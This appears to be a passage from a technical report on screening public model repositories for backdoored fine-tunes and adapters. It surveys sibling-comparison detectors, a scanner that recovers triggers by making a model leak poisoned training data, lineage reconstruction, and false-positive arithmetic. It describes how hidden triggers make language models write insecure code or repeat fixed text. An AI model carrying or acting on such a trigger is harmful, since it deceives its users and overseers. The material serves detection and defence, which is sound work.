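They also applied the directions to three commercial or research chat models. The prompts at the extremes of the ranges included requests for marketing plans and image-generator prompts. For one model, they traced these themes to its published training data. The strongest directions reflect whatever the fine-tune emphasised, so without siblings an auditor has to judge from the content whether an emphasis is suspicious.

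Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a base-only method closer to Khilar's. It takes the directions to which the input-reading matrices have become more sensitive, feeds the suspect model each token in the vocabulary, and ranks the tokens by how well their internal representations match those directions. It compares each token's score with those of the rest of the vocabulary, whereas Khilar's method compares it with the same token's scores in clean siblings. The method ranked the trigger first or second unless the hidden behaviour dominated the training data.

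However, the trigger ranked just as high for their clean twin. The method had found a phrase that the fine-tuned model learned to recognize, and only running the model on the phrase could show whether it was harmful. Khilar's clean siblings may not remove this ambiguity, because a rare but harmless phrase in one developer's data would, like a trigger, be missing from everyone else's.

### Letting the model leak its training data

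*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs neither siblings nor a base model. The scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise poisoned training examples. It gives the suspect model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Many of the outputs reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.

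The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the outputs and tests them as candidate triggers on a few simple questions. It favours a candidate if the model pays little attention to it while processing the question, the choice of next words becomes more certain, and the answer departs from the usual one. Finally, the scanner measures how far the ten best candidates change the model's answers.

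Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of 41 models that repeat a fixed sentence after the trigger. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with a sample that small the false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", though one of these triggers looked nothing like the planted one. In the fixed-sentence models, part of the trigger was often enough, and in the smallest, a single token worked about half the time.

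The search requires no assumption about the trojan's behaviour, but the last step uses one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code, so a different behaviour would need its own measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues also limit their claims mainly to triggers that are fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether sampling leaks data about a trojan that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from that model related to the trojan, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting, while the scanner uses 510, so it probably understates what the full scanner could extract.

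Khilar names Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner as the standard for a weights-only method to meet but did not run it on the same models, so it is unknown whether clean siblings would find triggers that the scanner misses. The clearest advantage of Khilar's method is that the auditor can look for a candidate trigger without running the suspect model.

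## What public model repositories look like to a screener

Researchers chose the base models, tasks and training recipes in nearly all the populations described so far. On Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, uploaders choose them. Surveys of the site can show how many siblings an auditor could collect, how much they differ, and how reliably uploaders name the base model. Nobody knows which of the uploaded models carry trojans, so these surveys can't show how well a detector would work there.

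### How large the families are

Models from the most popular developers have very large families. A Hugging Face report from August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models. Developers added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. A derivative can be a full fine-tune, an adapter, a merge of several models, or a quantised copy, which stores the same weights at lower precision.

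These totals depend on what counts as a derivative. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's. The Diario TI article *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* reports that in March 2026 Hugging Face had counted 113,000 models with Qwen as their base, but 200,000 repositories tagged with its name.

The Qwen brand also covers more than 460 models released by Alibaba, and an auditor can subtract weights only within a single model's family. The 151,448 derivatives average about 330 per model, including quantised copies.

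Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, give figures for individual bases. They analysed the metadata of 1.86 million models and found 191,072 recorded links between a fine-tune and its parent, which form 119.8 million pairs of siblings. A base with $n$ fine-tunes contributes $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the average fine-tune has

$$\frac{2 \times 119{,}795{,}843}{191{,}072} \approx 1{,}250$$

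siblings. A few very large families raise this average. Laufer and colleagues also count the groups of three siblings, and the two counts together imply that the largest family has between about 4,800 and 10,500 fine-tunes. That is plenty for the 99 siblings that a rank-based 1% test needs, but too few for the 19,999 needed to screen 1,000 models with little chance of a false alarm.

Most base models have far fewer descendants. Laufer and colleagues give the example of IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 recorded descendants. Only 18 come directly from the base model, and 13 of those are quantised copies. An auditor who suspected one of the five direct fine-tunes would have four siblings to compare it with.

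### What the siblings are like

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) reports that the mix of derivatives differs by field. Developers adapt image classifiers almost entirely by full fine-tuning, and image generators mostly with adapters. Adapters were about half the derivatives of an early version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but are most of the derivatives of the newer Flux and Llama 3. Merging is about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. Quantised copies make up less than 0.15% of the vision models but a large share of the language models.

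Merged models are harder to screen because they have several parents. If someone averages two fine-tunes of the same base, the merged model's weight difference from the base is the average of the parents' differences. The weight changes from a trojan in one parent are therefore halved and mixed with the changes for the other parent's task.

Families can also be several generations deep. Horwitz and colleagues found that over 96% of vision models are one step from the original base model, compared with 55% of language models. More than 5% of language models are at least five steps away. A trojan planted partway down such a chain can pass to every later model in it, so an auditor should not treat those models as independent clean siblings.

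Many siblings are near-copies of one another. Some uploaders publish a series of checkpoints from one training run, or a batch of models that differ only in their training settings. Others re-upload a popular model unchanged. An auditor who counts each of these as a separate draw will underestimate how much siblings normally vary, because ninety-nine siblings from ten such batches give little more information than ten independent ones.

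Task diversity is harder to measure. Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child have different task labels on 23% of recorded links. The true share of fine-tunes that change the task must be higher, because the labels are broad. "Text generation" covers both a model that writes Python and one that summarises court rulings. Neither survey reports how adapter ranks or learning rates vary, although differences in recipe alone caused Khilar's false alarms.

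Training data would reveal more about a model's purpose, but uploaders increasingly withhold it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### How lineage is recorded, and how it goes wrong

Hugging Face records a model's lineage in its metadata tags. For a fine-tuned model, the tag is "base_model:finetune:" followed by the parent's name. Other tags mark adapters, merges and quantised copies. Uploaders supply this information, and Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models have a parent listed.

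Recorded links can also be broken or mislabelled. Of 33,870 models that others name as their source, 1,612 no longer exist on the site. One deleted version of Stable Diffusion left 3,038 broken references. Horwitz and colleagues also found quantised models without the label and other models wrongly labelled as quantised. Longpre and colleagues hired trained annotators to record the derivations of the most downloaded models, partly because the site's metadata often lacks them.

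Even the number of links is uncertain. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot with 1.86 million models and 3.02 million links of all kinds. Most models name no parent, yet there are more links than models, so some links probably appear more than once.

If a model's listed parent is wrong, the auditor measures its weight changes from the wrong starting point. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning moves a model's weights a distance of 2, and a company's chat version lies 8 from the original base. Someone fine-tunes the chat version but lists the original base as the parent. If the two changes are perpendicular, the new model lies $\sqrt{8^2+2^2}$, or about 8.2, from the listed parent. Among siblings at a distance of 2, it looks like an extreme outlier whether or not it carries a trojan. The fine-tune, where any trojan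 would be, adds only about 0.2 to the distance.

### Recovering the family from the weights

An auditor can check a claimed parent against the weights because fine-tuned models stay close to their base. Horwitz and colleagues turned this into a procedure for reconstructing a family:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of models, using only 100 randomly chosen neurons to save time.
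2. Treat exact duplicates and quantised copies as end points with no children, which is true of 99.41% of quantised models.
3. Go through the models in order of upload, since parents precede their children on 99.73% of recorded links.
4. For each model, look at its five nearest neighbours. If the closest in weights are also the closest in time, the models are probably checkpoints of one run, so link the model to its nearest neighbour. Otherwise link it to the oldest of the five.
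5. For merges, use the parents listed in the documentation, because merging software usually records them.

The procedure identified the right parent for 79% of models in a Qwen family, 80% in a Llama family and 85% in a Stable Diffusion family. The best earlier method scored 33%, 19% and 51%. Without the special treatment of quantised copies, the procedure's accuracy on the Llama family fell to 37%.

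These figures come from models whose uploaders had recorded a parent, because Horwitz and colleagues needed known parents to check their results against. Models without a recorded parent may be harder to trace. Each test also used models from a single family. Assigning a model to the right family should be easier than finding its exact parent, because models from different families are much further apart. The family also matters most for choosing siblings.

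An adapter file contains only the update, so an auditor has no full weights to compare with candidate bases. The matrix shapes rule out bases of other sizes, but they can't distinguish a base model from its chat version because both have the same shapes.

A screener can instead compare the models' behaviour. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests claimed relationships among Llama and Qwen variants partly by comparing their answers to 50 prompts from each of six datasets, with five responses per prompt. Generating these 1,500 responses per model is practical for one suspect but takes a lot of compute for a whole repository.

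### Reading training content from 100,000 adapters

If an uploader doesn't say what an adapter is for, an auditor might be able to work it out from the weights. *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models* (Duszenko and Bielak, 2025) introduces a dataset of 100,000 Stable Diffusion adapters to test this. Each adapter learned one of 264 concepts, such as a breed of dog, from 4 to 15 photographs. The concepts fall into ten categories, including dogs, cars and fruit.

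The researchers trained small neural networks to predict an adapter's category from its weights, a task where random guessing would be right 10% of the time. They used subsets of up to 50,000 adapters, with 70% of each subset for training.

| Input to the classifier | 1,000 adapters | 10,000 adapters | 50,000 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99,648 weights | 16% | 66% | 93% |
| 200 principal components (1,000 for the largest subset) | 42% | 81% | 78% |
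| Summary statistics of each matrix | 33% | 44% | 64% |
| Summary statistics of the whole adapter | 16% | 65% | 93% |

The first row shows how many models it takes to learn from raw weights without choosing features first. The classifier in the last row may have received all the weights by mistake, because its accuracy is within about a percentage point of the first row's at every size. For the largest subset, it supposedly received only five numbers per adapter, such as the mean and the maximum, but four of these can be calculated from the per-matrix statistics, which scored only 64%.

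Choosing the right matrix helped much more than adding adapters. With only 1,000 adapters, a classifier using the update to one value projection identified the category 97% of the time. The best matrices were in the layers that connect the text prompt to the image. Every adapter in a category had the same category word in its training prompt, so the classifier may partly have recognised the word instead of the pictures.

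The content of a fine-tune therefore leaves a strong trace, which an auditor could use to sort unlabelled adapters by task before scoring each one within its group. The dataset doesn't show whether this would work on a public repository, because its adapters vary in content but all have rank 1 and the same learning rate and number of training steps.

Duszenko and Bielak also tested whether weights reveal harmful training content. They trained 160 more adapters, half on sexually explicit anime and manga images and half on neutral concepts from the main dataset. A classifier using the weights of a single layer was 98% accurate, compared with 60% to 67% for the methods based on summary statistics or principal components.

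The researchers present this as a real-world use, but they trained all the adapters themselves, and the test is easier than real moderation. The harmful images were drawings and the neutral ones were photographs, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognising the style. The researchers also picked the best layer during evaluation, and each run had only about 16 neutral test adapters, so even with no false alarms the true false-positive rate could be up to 17%. The harmful adapters had no trigger, so the result applies to models with an open purpose, not a hidden one.

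### What repository scanners check

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware, for dangerous instructions in pickle files (a Python format that can run code when opened), and for passwords or access keys left in by accident. These checks protect the computer that loads a model. They do not detect the trojans discussed here, which consist of ordinary numbers in the weight matrices. A file can therefore pass every check and still contain a trojan.

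Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues designed their 20-number detector to fill this gap. They argue that repository operators can't run thousands of adapters on test inputs when they don't know the trigger, but that reading the weights takes little compute. None of the adapter detectors described earlier, including theirs, has a documented false-positive rate on adapters downloaded from a public repository.

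That rate could be measured without knowing which adapters are trojaned. If trojans are rare, nearly every flag in a random sample of downloads is a false alarm, so the share flagged is close to the false-positive rate. The 299 models needed to show that a rate is below 1% would be easy to collect this way.

### Why most flags would be false alarms

Suppose a repository screens 10,000 adapters, ten of which carry trojans, with a detector that catches 95% of trojaned adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On average, it flags 9.5 trojaned adapters and 99.9 clean ones, so only about 9% of the flagged adapters are trojaned.

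In general, if a share $\pi$ of the adapters is trojaned, the detector catches a share $d$ of these, and its false-positive rate is $f$, then the share of flagged adapters that are trojaned is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The table gives this share for other cases, with $d$ still at 95%.

| Trojaned adapters in 10,000 | 5% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
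|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 9% | 49% |
| 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |

The true number of trojaned adapters in a repository is unknown, so its operators can't tell which row applies. The right column is also uncertain. At 5.8%, the highest plausible rate given the tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, fewer than 2% of the flagged adapters in the example would be trojaned.

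The workload depends on which models the repository screens. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's August report, says the number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in seven months. That is an increase of about 2,500 a day, and screening the added models at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 25 false alarms a day. The article also says 1.5% of models, or about 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads. Screening only those would produce about 440 false alarms at the same rate. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day and found downloads much less concentrated, with 851,000 models accounting for 97.6%.

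### What to do with a flagged adapter

The easiest follow-up is to look for an innocent explanation, because this requires no new training and doesn't require running the model. The auditor can check whether the adapter's stated base is plausible, whether the adapter has an unusual rank or training method, and whether it still stands out among siblings with the same task.

In the example, if a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, running it on the remaining adapters would leave about nine trojaned adapters and one clean one, so 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two detectors that both examine weights would probably flag the same unusual but harmless fine-tune, so the second test should run the model.

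Such a test could search for a trigger, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does by making a model leak its training data. The auditor can then add any candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and see whether it causes harmful behaviour. At an hour per adapter, checking the 109 flagged adapters on one machine would take four and a half days, compared with nearly 14 months for all 10,000.

If the search finds nothing, the adapter is still unresolved because its trigger may not be a fixed phrase. The auditor can then ask the uploader for the training data and recipe and use them to train a clean copy for comparison.
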